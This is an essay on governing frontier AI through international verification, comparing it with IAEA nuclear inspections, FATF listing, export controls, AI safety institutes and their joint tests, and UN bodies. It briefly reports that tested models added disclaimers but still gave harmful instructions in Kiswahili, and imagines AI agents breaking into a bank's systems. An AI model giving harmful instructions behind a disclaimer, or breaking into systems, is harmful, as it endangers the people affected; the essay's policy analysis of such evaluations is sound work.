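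The Board had last reported Iran in 2006. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts that the Council responded by ordering Iran to halt some of its nuclear work, and imposed several rounds of sanctions when it didn't. The most important difference for the Council in 2026 was that Russia and China were no longer willing to act.

Iran blames the attacks, and its ambassador to the agency said that holding Iran responsible would reverse cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Iran refuses to discuss inspections while the American president threatens its nuclear facilities, and its parliament has debated leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Grossi is right that access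 remains a legal obligation, but a government that expects more bombing has an obvious motive to hide its uranium, whether or not it wants a weapon.

This sequence does not prove that the Board's finding caused the attack, but governments that host large data centres will notice the timing. A register of AI chips would also be a list of targets for a hostile air force or hackers, and a finding of non-compliance might give the attacker an excuse. States negotiating an inspection agreement would have good reason to demand a promise that nobody will attack declared sites.

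Iran has also complained to the IAEA about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. Baker and colleagues want whistleblowers to help verify AI agreements. If a rival government paid these whistleblowers, the host country would probably treat them as spies. The institution would therefore do better to receive their reports itself and keep any rewards separate from national intelligence agencies.

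### Chips compared with uranium

Nuclear inspection is possible because a bomb requires a material that is rare, hard to make and easy to measure. Advanced chips share some of these properties. Their supply depends heavily on TSMC and ASML, so it is more concentrated than uranium mining. Chips are also separate objects, so inspectors can count them more easily than they can measure plutonium dissolved in acid. The largest data centres, like enrichment plants, are few, expensive and conspicuous.

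Mauricio Baker, who later led the RAND paper on verification, concluded in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) that with certain preparations, the foreseeable problems of verifying an AI treaty would be no worse than those nuclear arms control had managed. The preparations include secure hardware, which does not yet exist in the necessary form.

Time weakens the likeness. Physics largely determines how much plutonium a bomb needs, so the agency has been able to use its 8 kg standard for decades. By contrast, the computation needed to train a model of a given ability had halved about every eight months, as Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. If that continued for three years, the 100,000-chip site in the earlier example could be much smaller and still train an equally capable model in 29 days:

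36 ÷ 8 = 4.5 halvings

100,000 ÷ 2^4.5 ≈ 4,400 chips

That is well below the 10,000 chips or so that satellites can reliably detect.

Uranium's enrichment level also helps distinguish peaceful from military use. The reactor at Bushehr runs on uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent, while weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 per cent. Iran's stock, at 60 per cent, is far above the level such a power station needs. Chips have no comparable measure. The same chip can answer a hospital's questions and later train a hacking model, and people can use that model either to find and repair flaws in a network or to break into it. Inspectors would therefore need to do more than count chips.

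### What copying changes

The comparison fails most clearly for model weights. Stealing 8 kg of plutonium leaves the stock 8 kg short, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so an inspector who checks the inventory finds nothing missing. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. After a single theft, a thief can make ten thousand copies of the model, whereas ten bombs require about ten times as much plutonium as one.

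Copying also limits what punishment can achieve. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad in return for relief from sanctions. Once a model has been downloaded, nobody can recover every copy, so a fine or an embargo might deter the next developer but would not undo the release. The most important rules for weights are therefore those a government can enforce before release, including rules on protecting the files from theft.

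Control over chips would still be useful after a model leaked. Running thousands of copies at once requires a great many chips, so a shortage could prevent a thief from operating AI agents on that scale. The shortage would do little to stop a few people from using a single copy for help with a virus, because one or two servers could run that copy.

### Who accepts inspection, and in return for what

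Governments own many of the world's nuclear plants and closely license the rest. The leading AI developers are mostly private companies with shareholders and foreign customers, so a government that promised inspections would first need a law requiring the companies to admit the inspectors. Enforcement might then be easier than in the nuclear case. Iran has endured sanctions for most of the past twenty years, whereas a company that lost its electricity supply, bank accounts or largest customers would probably give in within weeks. Enforcement would be harder if a government protected its leading company because it valued the technology.

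Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states gave up nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian technology and a promise from the five nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. Inspections therefore fell mainly on countries without nuclear weapons, and the nuclear powers helped to police those countries. A treaty on frontier AI would instead have to inspect mainly the United States and China, which have the most to lose from restraint.

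The leaders' promise of wider access to AI gives Kenya or Moldova a reason to join, but it offers little to the United States or China. Those two might accept inspection if each feared the other's accidents or a third party getting hold of a dangerous model. The United States and the Soviet Union, though enemies, supported the nuclear treaty out of a similar shared fear that dozens of other countries would get the bomb. In September 2026 the United States still saw no need for global controls on AI, so the lack of a shared fear is the weakest part of the analogy for now.

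### What one government did in June 2026

On 23 November 2026 Guterres asked states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year and to establish "independent, credible oversight", according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Oversight can expose a breach without punishing it. The quickest way to add a penalty would be through the law of the country where the developer operates.

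The United States had shown in June how quickly enforcement can work. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, the laws that restrict what Americans may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, after 19 days. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) gives these dates, and Fortune reports that the suspension was total. OpenAI also delayed the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Fortune reports that OpenAI was forced to do this, while Lawfare describes a government request.

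The episode shows that a government can stop a frontier company. A single government department took two leading models off the market without a treaty, an international inspector or a United Nations vote. The order worked because Anthropic is an American company with American offices. It would have had little effect on a Chinese developer or on a model whose weights were already public. Foreign customers had to accept a decision that their governments had no part in.

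It is much weaker evidence that the United States would enforce an international standard. An executive order the same month had set up a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models and disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare describes a licensing system in practice. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November. Other governments therefore had no good way to judge whether U.S. officials had acted on a danger that would also worry those governments or for a purely American reason.

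A licensing law could connect such a power to the proposed institution. A developer would need a licence to release a frontier model. If the institution published a finding that the developer had skipped the independent tests, the national regulator would have, say, ten days to suspend the licence or explain publicly why it had not. The regulator would keep the final decision, which should make the arrangement easier for a large state to accept. It could still protect a national champion, but it would have to give its reasons publicly.

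The EU already has part of such a system. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. These powers reach foreign companies that want European customers, but a company can choose to give up those customers instead of complying. Meta withheld some of its models from the EU in 2024, citing uncertainty about the rules.

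OpenAI wants an international organisation that can do more than report breaches. Its chief executive and chief scientist wrote that the body should enable coordinated action, including "slowing frontier development when needed", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. National licensing could slow development only if several governments suspended licences at about the same time. Each government would be tempted to wait for the others, because its companies would lose ground to rivals if they stopped first.

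### Certifying governments

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a scheme, limited to civilian AI, that would put states that stay outside at a disadvantage. States that agree on minimum standards would found an International AI Organization, and each would write the standards into its own law, for example through licensing and liability for harm. The organisation would then check whether each government enforces that law. It would certify whole jurisdictions, not individual companies or models, somewhat as ICAO audits governments.

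The certificate would matter because members would restrict trade with uncertified jurisdictions. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from those jurisdictions, and could also stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to them. Trager and colleagues suggest that the organisation could make both restrictions a condition of certification, so a country would have to impose them to keep its own certificate.

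Suppose Germany and Singapore hold certificates and a neighbouring country does not. A company there makes medical scanners that use its own AI model to read the images. Germany would turn the scanners away at the border even if the company had tested the model perfectly, because the company's government does not supervise AI developers properly. The scheme's most attractive feature is that it gives such exporters a strong motive to lobby their governments for better supervision, which they might otherwise oppose.

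Certifying governments is also rather unfair to careful companies in badly governed countries. The organisation might want to let these companies apply for individual exemptions, but it would then have to do much of the company inspection that certifying governments was supposed to avoid.

A bigger problem is finding the AI in a product. The model inside a scanner is easy to identify, but a modern car contains software from many suppliers, and any of their programmers may have used an uncertified model to write a few lines. If customs officers counted that code as AI in the supply chain, they would have to stop much of world trade. If they counted only models that run inside the product, a country could use dangerous AI in its factories and laboratories and still export freely.

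*The Governance Misspecification Problem* describes how rules fail when they depend on a poor stand-in for what their drafters care about. Its nuclear example is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which banned putting nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union developed missiles that entered orbital paths but came down before completing a circuit, so they did not break the treaty. The two superpowers agreed on a better ban in 1979. The phrase "goods that embody AI" looks just as easy to exploit, and AI exporters would find the gaps sooner than missile designers did.

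The companion paper *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* gives the scheme qualified support. It compares nine policy areas by whether harm crosses borders, whether companies can avoid rules by moving to laxer countries, whether governments differ in their capacity, and whether rules need to fit together. It finds strong benefits from international work on model evaluations and on the oversight of computing providers, which a certified government would have to supervise. The benefits are lower or mixed for chip distribution. Chip controls may still be useful without a worldwide organisation, since a handful of governments already host the main suppliers.

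The size of the United States is a more serious difficulty for the countries that signed the Call. If it stayed out and the organisation refused it a certificate, Germany and Canada would have to ban American products that contain AI. Their own companies would suffer first, and Washington would retaliate. The threat of a ban would be believable against a small country hoping to attract reckless developers, but much less so against the United States, where most of the leading developers are. Without the United States, the scheme could still prevent a race to the bottom among everyone else, though that would be less than its design suggests.

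### Lists, chips and vetoes

Public listing can put pressure on a country without an import ban. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body in Paris, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It has no treaty and can't fine anyone. Assessors visit a country, rate its laws and check whether they work in practice. A country with serious weaknesses gets time to improve. If it doesn't, the FATF puts it on a public "grey list" and agrees with its government on a plan to fix them. Banks abroad then check customers from that country more closely or stop dealing with them.

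*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP after a country was listed. Five of the countries behind the Call have been listed themselves, namely Iceland, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates, South Africa and Kenya. Their governments know from experience that a body without legal power can make a finance ministry do a great deal of work. Iceland got off the list after a year, but South Africa needed more than two and a half years, during which it had to show, among other things, that it was investigating complex money laundering.

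The proposed institution could publish a similar list of governments that host frontier developers but do not supervise them. It would need other businesses to act on the list, as banks do with the existing one. Insurers might charge more to cover a hospital that used a model from a listed country, and large companies might refuse to buy such a model. Both are plausible, but neither would happen automatically, because no law requires businesses to investigate where their AI comes from as thoroughly as banks must investigate their customers.

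The FATF has had less success with determined or powerful states. Iran and North Korea have spent years on its harsher "black list" and kept their nuclear programmes. In 2016 its assessors gave the United States the lowest rating for transparency about who owns companies, but the FATF never put the country on the grey list. An AI list might likewise be more effective against countries such as Kenya than against the United States.

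Export controls on chips are a more physical means of enforcement. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan restrict some of the machines that make them. If the institution found that a state was hiding a large training run, these governments could block further deliveries to it. The signatories have more influence over chipmaking equipment than over software. ASML, a Dutch company that makes chipmaking machines, depends on mirrors and lasers from German companies. But its machines also contain American technology, so the Dutch and German governments could not easily use them as leverage against American wishes.

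A country refused new chips could keep using the ones it already has. It would fall behind only gradually, as rivals bought newer models, so refusing delivery is a poor response to a dangerous run that will finish in 29 days. It also gives the country a reason to build its own chip factories. The supplier may also use export controls for purposes other than safety. In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. Other governments will find it hard to treat a restriction as the penalty for breaking a safety rule if the US will lift it for money.

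The Security Council could order every UN member to apply such an embargo if nine of its fifteen members voted for it and none of the five permanent members vetoed it. The permanent members include the United States and China, so the Council could not punish either of the countries whose companies matter most. Russia, Britain and France could also protect themselves or an ally, as Russia and China did for Iran.

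The Council might still act against a small state that let a reckless developer set up there, if the United States and China both felt threatened. It acted within days of North Korea's first nuclear test, but by then North Korea already had the bomb and had been out of the treaty for more than three years. If the Council waited for equally dramatic proof about an AI model, its embargo might begin after the weights had been copied.

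## Division of work with AI safety institutes and existing UN bodies

Before a regulator suspends a developer's licence, it needs a test result that other governments believe. Most of the people who can produce one for a frontier model work for the developers, for private organisations such as METR, or for a few national AI safety institutes. In the text published by the President of Finland, the leaders ask states to build on existing mechanisms. The institutes are the obvious ones to use for testing. The UN also has a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI, but neither tests models.

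### The institutes that test models now

Britain's AISI has tested models from leading American developers before release, but it has no legal right to do so and relies on the companies to give it access voluntarily. An Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), puts the American centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. By 2025, AISI had more than 100 technical staff. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credits it with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful agents, but considers its position delicate as calls for regulation grow. Companies have less reason to volunteer models for testing if they expect the results to reach a regulator.

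The American centre began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest change seems to follow an executive order of 29 September 2026 in which President Trump replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026).

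CAISI, which is housed in the standards agency NIST, also relies on voluntary agreements. Those with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024, and it signed others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the centre renegotiated the two older agreements and that the government can evaluate models before their public release.

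Few government bodies are likely to have better access to unreleased models than CAISSI, but it is poorly equipped to use that access. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. The centre also stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

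The EU AI Office has legal powers that AISI and CAISI lack. Under the AI Act, the Commission can impose the fines described earlier, evaluate a model itself, appoint outside experts and demand technical access, including to source code. The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, though many worked on other matters. But a developer can avoid the office's scrutiny of a new model by keeping it off the European market.

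Kenya's institute is much less well equipped. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate, but found no public record that it has its own computing power.

### The Network and its joint tests

Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to changing priorities and the pace of AI development. The American centre had dropped "safety" from its name six months earlier,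 so the network's new name probably also made it easier for the United States to stay.

Five of the Network's ten members back the Call: Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and, through von der Leyen, the EU. Of the twenty countries that back the Call, four have their own seat in the Network, eight share the EU's seat, and the other eight, including Norway and South Africa, have no seat.

The members have published three joint tests. For the pilot in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three public sets of questions about school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages. Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* describes how the teams recorded details such as the randomness setting and the limit on answer length, and ran the questions on two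 testing platforms, which let them see how their methods affected the scores. The pilot was useful groundwork, but the questions did not test for dangerous abilities, and anyone could already download the model.

A larger exercise followed in 2025, published as *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026). Singapore ran the tests in ten languages on its own platform, and Kenya annotated and analysed the answers in Kiswahili. One weakness in the Kiswahili answers was that models added a disclaimer but still gave some of the harmful instructions.

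The July 2025 exercise dealt with AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cybersecurity. In Singapore's part, two models acted as agents in nine languages and two others judged their behaviour. According to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the members mainly wanted to learn about evaluation methods, not to rate the models. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) notes that the EU AI Office was one of three members to run the cybersecurity tests. The United States did not take part. Adan and colleagues found no later published exercise.

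In all three exercises, the lead institutes also ran the models. In the agent tests, Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but the lead institute supplied the scoring tools and, according to the reports, ran the tasks. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so Kenya's staff were among the people best able to spot the errors, but they had little control over the tools that made them.

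Money does not fully explain this, because Canada, a rich country, has no documented model runs either. The records don't show whether Kenya and Canada chose their roles, and the reports may describe the leaders' work in more detail.

In July 2026 the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed their first guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It covers tests that use existing questions and can be graded by a computer. It leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and studies of whether a model helps people do something they otherwise couldn't. A capability threshold for cyberattack or biological weapons would depend mostly on these three kinds of evaluation. The members plan to cover agents next, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation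 best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

Institutes therefore use the Network to compare methods, and nobody has asked it to certify that a model is safe. Some governments and companies would like it to do more. The Paris Call of 9 November 2026, published in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), gives it a possible role in making results comparable and available across regions.

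### The UN's Panel and Dialogue

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by resolution in August 2025. The Panel's forty experts serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The United States voted against their appointment in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the safety chapter of the EU code, co-chairs the Panel.

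The Panel's job is to assess existing research and write a yearly summary that informs policy without prescribing it. It does not cover military uses of AI. It has no laboratory and no right to see unreleased models.

The Dialogue is a meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners, at which the Panel presents its report. The General Assembly scheduled the first session for Geneva in July 2026, alongside the AI for Good summit, and the next for New York in 2027. A session lasts two days at most and cannot adopt binding rules.

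A yearly report would be too infrequent to give timely warning, because models can improve a lot in twelve months. But the Panel can issue warnings without waiting for the Dialogue, as it did in September about "unravelling" safeguards. It could advise governments on which abilities need a threshold and revise the list each year, but another body would have to determine whether a particular model had crossed one.

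Incident reporting would be divided in a similar way. Bengio asked the Security Council for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting system, according to Xinhua. His Panel could draft the definition, but forty part-time experts can't handle urgent reports at all hours, such as a company reporting that its agents have broken into a bank's systems.

### An American model in Kenya

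An American company might plan to sell a new frontier model in Kenya, where a mobile-money firm wants to use it as an agent that answers customers in Kiswahili and moves their money. The Kenyan government might worry that a fraudster could get the agent to make a payment, and that criminals could use the same model to break into Kenyan banks.

The fraud risk depends on local language and habits, and Kenyan evaluators could study much of it by using the finished product. The hacking risk comes from the model itself, so measuring it properly requires testing the model with its safeguards off, preferably before release.

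The proposed institution could help Kenya as a secretariat that coordinates the national institutes, as an accreditor that recognises other evaluators' results, or as a testing body with its own staff.

| Institution | Who tests the model | Who sees the full results | Who pays for the tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secretariat | A national institute with access, such as CAISSI or AISI | That institute and the developer | That institute's taxpayers |
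| Accreditor | Any recognised evaluator | The evaluator, the developer and perhaps Kenya's regulator | The developer |
| Testing body | The institution's own staff | The institution and the developer | Member states |

If the institution were a **secretariat**, Kenya would send it the request and the fraud tasks, and the secretariat would look for an institute with access to the model. CAISSI might run the tasks alongside its own hacking tests and send Kenya a summary. This would be cheap and quick to set up, because the Network already does some of the coordination. But Kenya would still be writing questions for someone else to run, as it did in the joint tests.

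If the American government stopped CAISSI from sharing its findings, the secretariat could turn to AISI, which could help only if the company agreed. If AISI could not help, Kenya would have to wait until the model was on sale and test it as an ordinary customer. An open-weight model would be easier to test. CAISSI assessed the Chinese model GLM-5.2, whose weights are public, and any institute with enough computing power could do the same without permission.

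The British–Norwegian statement of 12 November 2026 shows on a small scale what voluntary cooperation between institutes provides. The text published by the Cabinet Office assigns the planned sharing of test methods to AISI and its counterpart AI Norway, with help from the two countries' cybersecurity agencies. This gives Norway, which has no seat in the Network, a useful connection to the Network's coordinator. But the statement creates no legal obligations, depends on available resources, and contains no promise that Norway will get access to unreleased models or the results of particular tests. Norway is a close ally of Britain, so Kenya is unlikely to get better terms.

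The proposed institution could accredit AI evaluators, as accreditation bodies already do for product-testing laboratories. Those bodies check a laboratory's staff, equipment and methods, and authorities abroad then accept its reports, so an exporter does not have to pay for the same test in every country. With AI evaluators accredited in the same way, Kenya, for example, would accept a report from any accredited evaluator, whether METR in California or an institute in Nairobi.

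If the developer chose and paid the evaluator, the evaluator would have a reason to be lenient. The institution could reduce this conflict of interest by collecting the fee and assigning the evaluator itself.

An accreditor would also need a test of which evaluators qualify. One candidate is AEF-1, a list of minimum conditions that the AI Evaluator Forum published in 2025. It requires that evaluators have enough access, computing power and time, and that they be free to choose their methods and present their findings. Adan and colleagues compared eight evaluations involving African evaluators with this list, and none documented that those evaluators had all the conditions. They add that few academic evaluations anywhere would. An accreditor that applied the list strictly might therefore recognise mostly evaluators from rich countries.

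The American government could still prevent the test, for example by using export controls to stop foreign evaluators from handling the model. But Kenya would then have some leverage. A mobile-money firm needs permission from Kenya's central bank, which could require a recognised report before the firm uses an AI agent for payments. The American company would lose the firm as a customer until it produced the report. This requirement would not affect criminals who used the model from abroad.

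As a testing body, the institution would hire evaluators and send them to the company, or use a trusted cluster of the kind Baker and colleagues propose. A body the size of AISI would cost about $80 million a year, and it would have to compete for staff with the companies it tested. Kenya would get its answer from an organisation it belonged to, which is probably the most trustworthy source it could have.

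However, international staff need visas, and an American export control would stop them as easily as it would stop a Kenyan. The institution could publish that the United States had refused access, which would at least warn other buyers. None of the three arrangements would get Kenya an early test of the model if the United States objected.

### Secrecy and the home government

Even a willing home government may not be able to show Kenya everything. Under the May 2026 agreements, American officials can test models in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). Kenyan evaluators and most employees of an international body would not normally have American security clearance. Some of this secrecy is sensible, because a good test of whether a model can help with biological weapons contains dangerous questions.

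Evaluations don't have to be entirely secret. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* assigns the centre to lead unclassified evaluations, including some of risks to national security. Canada's institute argues for "selective disclosure", in which evaluators explain a test's purpose and method but withhold sensitive data. A few evaluators with security clearance could run the tests for weapons risks and tell Kenya only which level the model had reached, while Kenyan staff ran the fraud tests.

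Kenya would still have to believe the cleared evaluators, and CAISSI's mandate gives it a reason to doubt them. The centre is supposed to represent American interests abroad, protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and ensure American dominance of international standards. A Kenyan regulator looking for grounds to restrict an American model would be asking for evidence from an agency whose job includes resisting such restrictions.

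The centre is also moving closer to the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House. Some people welcome this because it could well bring the centre more attention and money, but it would not reassure Kenya. Kenya also cannot check the tests against the American framework, which the White House finished in August but has not published, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

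AISI has a better record of publishing, but it is also part of a national government, which may not want to quarrel with Washington or drive away AI companies. An accreditor could require every recognised institute to publish its main findings without a minister's approval. CAISI would probably fail that test now. The accreditor would then have to turn away an institute with unusually good access to American models or relax the rule, and it would face heavy pressure to relax the rule.

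### Repeated tests

Developers could fairly complain if CAISI, AISI, the EU AI Office and a new institution each demanded the same biological test. Repeating the test takes staff time, and each additional evaluator creates another opportunity for theft. A new institution that ran tests would add to this problem unless national institutes gave up some of their work, which they have no obvious reason to do.

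Some repeat testing is worthwhile, though, because an evaluator can be wrong or have to suspend some of its tests, as AISI did in 2026. Governments could accept one recognised report for routine questions and ask for a second evaluation when the result would decide whether a model is released or trigger an international meeting.

This favours an accreditor with its own small testing team. The team could repeat a few important tests and check whether recognised evaluators were doing their work properly, without examining every model. It would need far fewer people than a full testing body. A secretariat would be easier to agree on, but it could do little about an institute that withheld unfavourable findings.

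### Expertise outside the rich countries

The leaders asked for every region to have expertise as well as trusted evaluation. Receiving a reliable report from London would not give people in Nairobi the skills to question it or to test the next model.

Adan and colleagues suggest improving joint tests by giving each participant direct access to the models and having it lead the work on at least one kind of harm, including the scoring. The terms of access would be in writing and last several years, and participants could publish separately and keep using the tests they had helped to build. In their example, Kenya would lead the work on mobile-money fraud, and AISI might use the Kenyan tests to check models sold in Britain.

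Shared control could reduce consistency, since ten institutes with ten scoring methods would produce results that nobody could compare. A common method for recording and checking scores would limit the problem without leaving every decision to the richest members.

Lack of computing power is a real obstacle. Adan and colleagues cite a UN estimate that only 5 per cent of Africa's AI specialists have the computing power they need. But some useful work needs very little. The Ugandan group Sunbird AI used about 20 hours of processing on advanced chips for a study of speech recognition in African languages. Hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans for another study, which researchers in Barcelona ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card. The African hospitals neither designed that study nor analysed the data, and a shortage of chips can't have been the reason. Testing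 a frontier model for hacking would need much more computing power than either study, but testing a payment agent for fraud in Kiswahili would mainly require access to the product and people who know how Kenyan fraudsters work.

These evaluators need steady jobs. All twelve African projects that Adan and colleagues examined depended on grants, free computing credits or other temporary support. A payment agent that passes its test in March may be running on a different model by June, and by then the grant may have ended and the evaluators may have found other work.

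## Legal routes, membership and money

A permanent institution could give evaluators steady jobs, but governments would first have to create it and pay for it. The signatories do not say how in the text published by the President of Finland. They could ask the UN General Assembly to create the institution by resolution, negotiate a treaty, assign the work to an existing body, or start a club that other countries could join later.

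| Route | Who must agree | Can it bind states? | Could it inspect? | Who pays | A comparable case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assembly resolution | A majority of UN members voting, sometimes two-thirds | No | Only if the host country consents | The UN budget or donors | UN AI Panel: 17 months |
| New treaty | Every state that joins | Yes, its members | If the treaty or a later agreement allows it | Members, in fixed shares | IAEA: 3 years and 8 months |
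| Existing body | That body's members | Depends on its founding text | Usually only with new consent | Its own budget, plus new money | Financial Action Task Force, terrorist financing: 7 weeks |
| Club | The founding states | Only members, if they choose | On members' territory | Members | China's AI cooperation organisation: 1 year |

### A General Assembly resolution

Article 22 of the UN Charter lets the General Assembly set up whatever subsidiary organs it needs. UNICEF began this way in 1946. Most resolutions need a simple majority of the members voting, but Article 18 requires two-thirds for budgetary and other important questions. No country has a veto, which is the main attraction of this route.

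The drawback is that the Assembly can generally only make recommendations to states and can't give a subsidiary organ powers over them that it lacks itself. In December 2016 it voted 105 to 15 to create a body that collects evidence of crimes committed in Syria. The Syrian government rejected the body, so for years the investigators had to work from outside the country. An AI institution created by the Assembly could receive incident reports and publish findings about a developer, but it could not enter a data centre without the host government's consent.

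The UN's AI Panel and Dialogue are the closest precedent. Governments agreed to create them in the Global Digital Compact in September 2024, then negotiated the details for several months, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. The General Assembly adopted the terms without a vote on 26 August 2025. The Panel's experts began work on 12 February 2026, as Mills (2026) notes in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*.

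Seventeen months is fast for the UN, but both bodies only advise and discuss. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) also limits them to non-military AI, as the fourth revised draft already did that July. The same limit would be a bigger problem for an institution that verified compliance with standards, because a developer can supply the same model to a hospital and an army, and its government could refuse an inspection by citing the military use.

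A vote in November 2026 suggests that agreement is becoming harder to reach. Russia introduced a draft resolution that would confirm the UN as a forum where governments discuss how civilian AI can serve development. An Assembly committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Norway, which had launched the Call two months earlier, voted against it. Ireland objected for the EU, and Canada objected for itself, Australia and New Zealand.

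Canada described its objections as mainly procedural, so the vote is poor evidence of what these countries think of a new institution. It is more useful as an example of how votes are counted. Abstentions are excluded, so the draft won 79 of 136 votes, or 58 per cent. A two-thirds majority would have required 91.

### How the IAEA got its treaty

A treaty can impose duties that a resolution can't, but only on states that ratify it. In the United States, ratification normally requires approval by two-thirds of the senators voting. The IAEA is an encouraging precedent because both superpowers joined it during the Cold War.

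An earlier attempt at nuclear control, between 1946 and 1948, had failed. The United States proposed an international authority to own and manage nuclear energy, which the Soviet Union regarded as an unacceptable limit on its sovereignty, according to the IAEA Bulletin (2006). On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower made a more modest proposal, under which countries with nuclear material would give some of it to an agency to distribute for peaceful uses such as electricity. The US State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations* records his argument that this could begin without the "mutual suspicions" that a worldwide inspection system would cause.

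The Soviet Union replied in April 1954 that countries should first renounce the use of nuclear weapons. The Americans went ahead without it, first with Britain and Canada, then also with France and the main uranium producers outside the Soviet bloc: Belgium, South Africa, Australia and Portugal. That November the Soviet Union dropped its condition, and in July 1955 it offered the future agency 50 kg of nuclear material.

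In August 1955 the eight countries sent a draft Statute to 84 governments, many of which complained that they had too little say. The eight promised a conference open to all of them and invited the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil to help revise the text. The twelve countries agreed on a new version in April 1956, and 81 countries adopted the Statute on 23 October, according to *The origins of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (Goldschmidt, 1977). United Nations treaty records show that the Soviet Union ratified it in April 1957. The United States, Britain, France and Canada followed on 29 July, the day it came into force.

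### What drew in both superpowers

Joining required very little of the superpowers. James Wadsworth, who led the American delegation, told his government in his 1956 *Report of the Chairman United States Delegation to the Working Level Meeting* that the Statute committed a member only to paying its share of a small administrative budget. A superpower did not have to hand over any nuclear material, admit inspectors or let the agency supervise its existing nuclear deals. Inspection was a condition of receiving the agency's help.

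The two sides also compromised on control. The Soviet Union had wanted the General Assembly and the Security Council, where it had a veto, to supervise the agency. It settled for an agency that reports to them. The Americans accepted a larger Board than they wanted, but Wadsworth expected at least 13 of its first 23 members to side with the West. In April 1956 the Soviet Union was still asking for a clause on respect for states' sovereign rights, and the final IAEA Statute contains one.

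The AI equivalent of Eisenhower's uranium would be access to advanced models or to computing power. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, suggest offering such access to countries that accept common rules, but warn that distributing powerful general-purpose models could spread dangerous abilities. Letting a country use a model through a website, with its safeguards on, would be safer than giving it a copy of the weights, though its government might not consider website access much of a reward.

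The United States and China might join an institution on the terms of the 1956 bargain, since other countries would undergo most of the inspections. Those terms would therefore be a poor way to verify what American and Chinese developers do.

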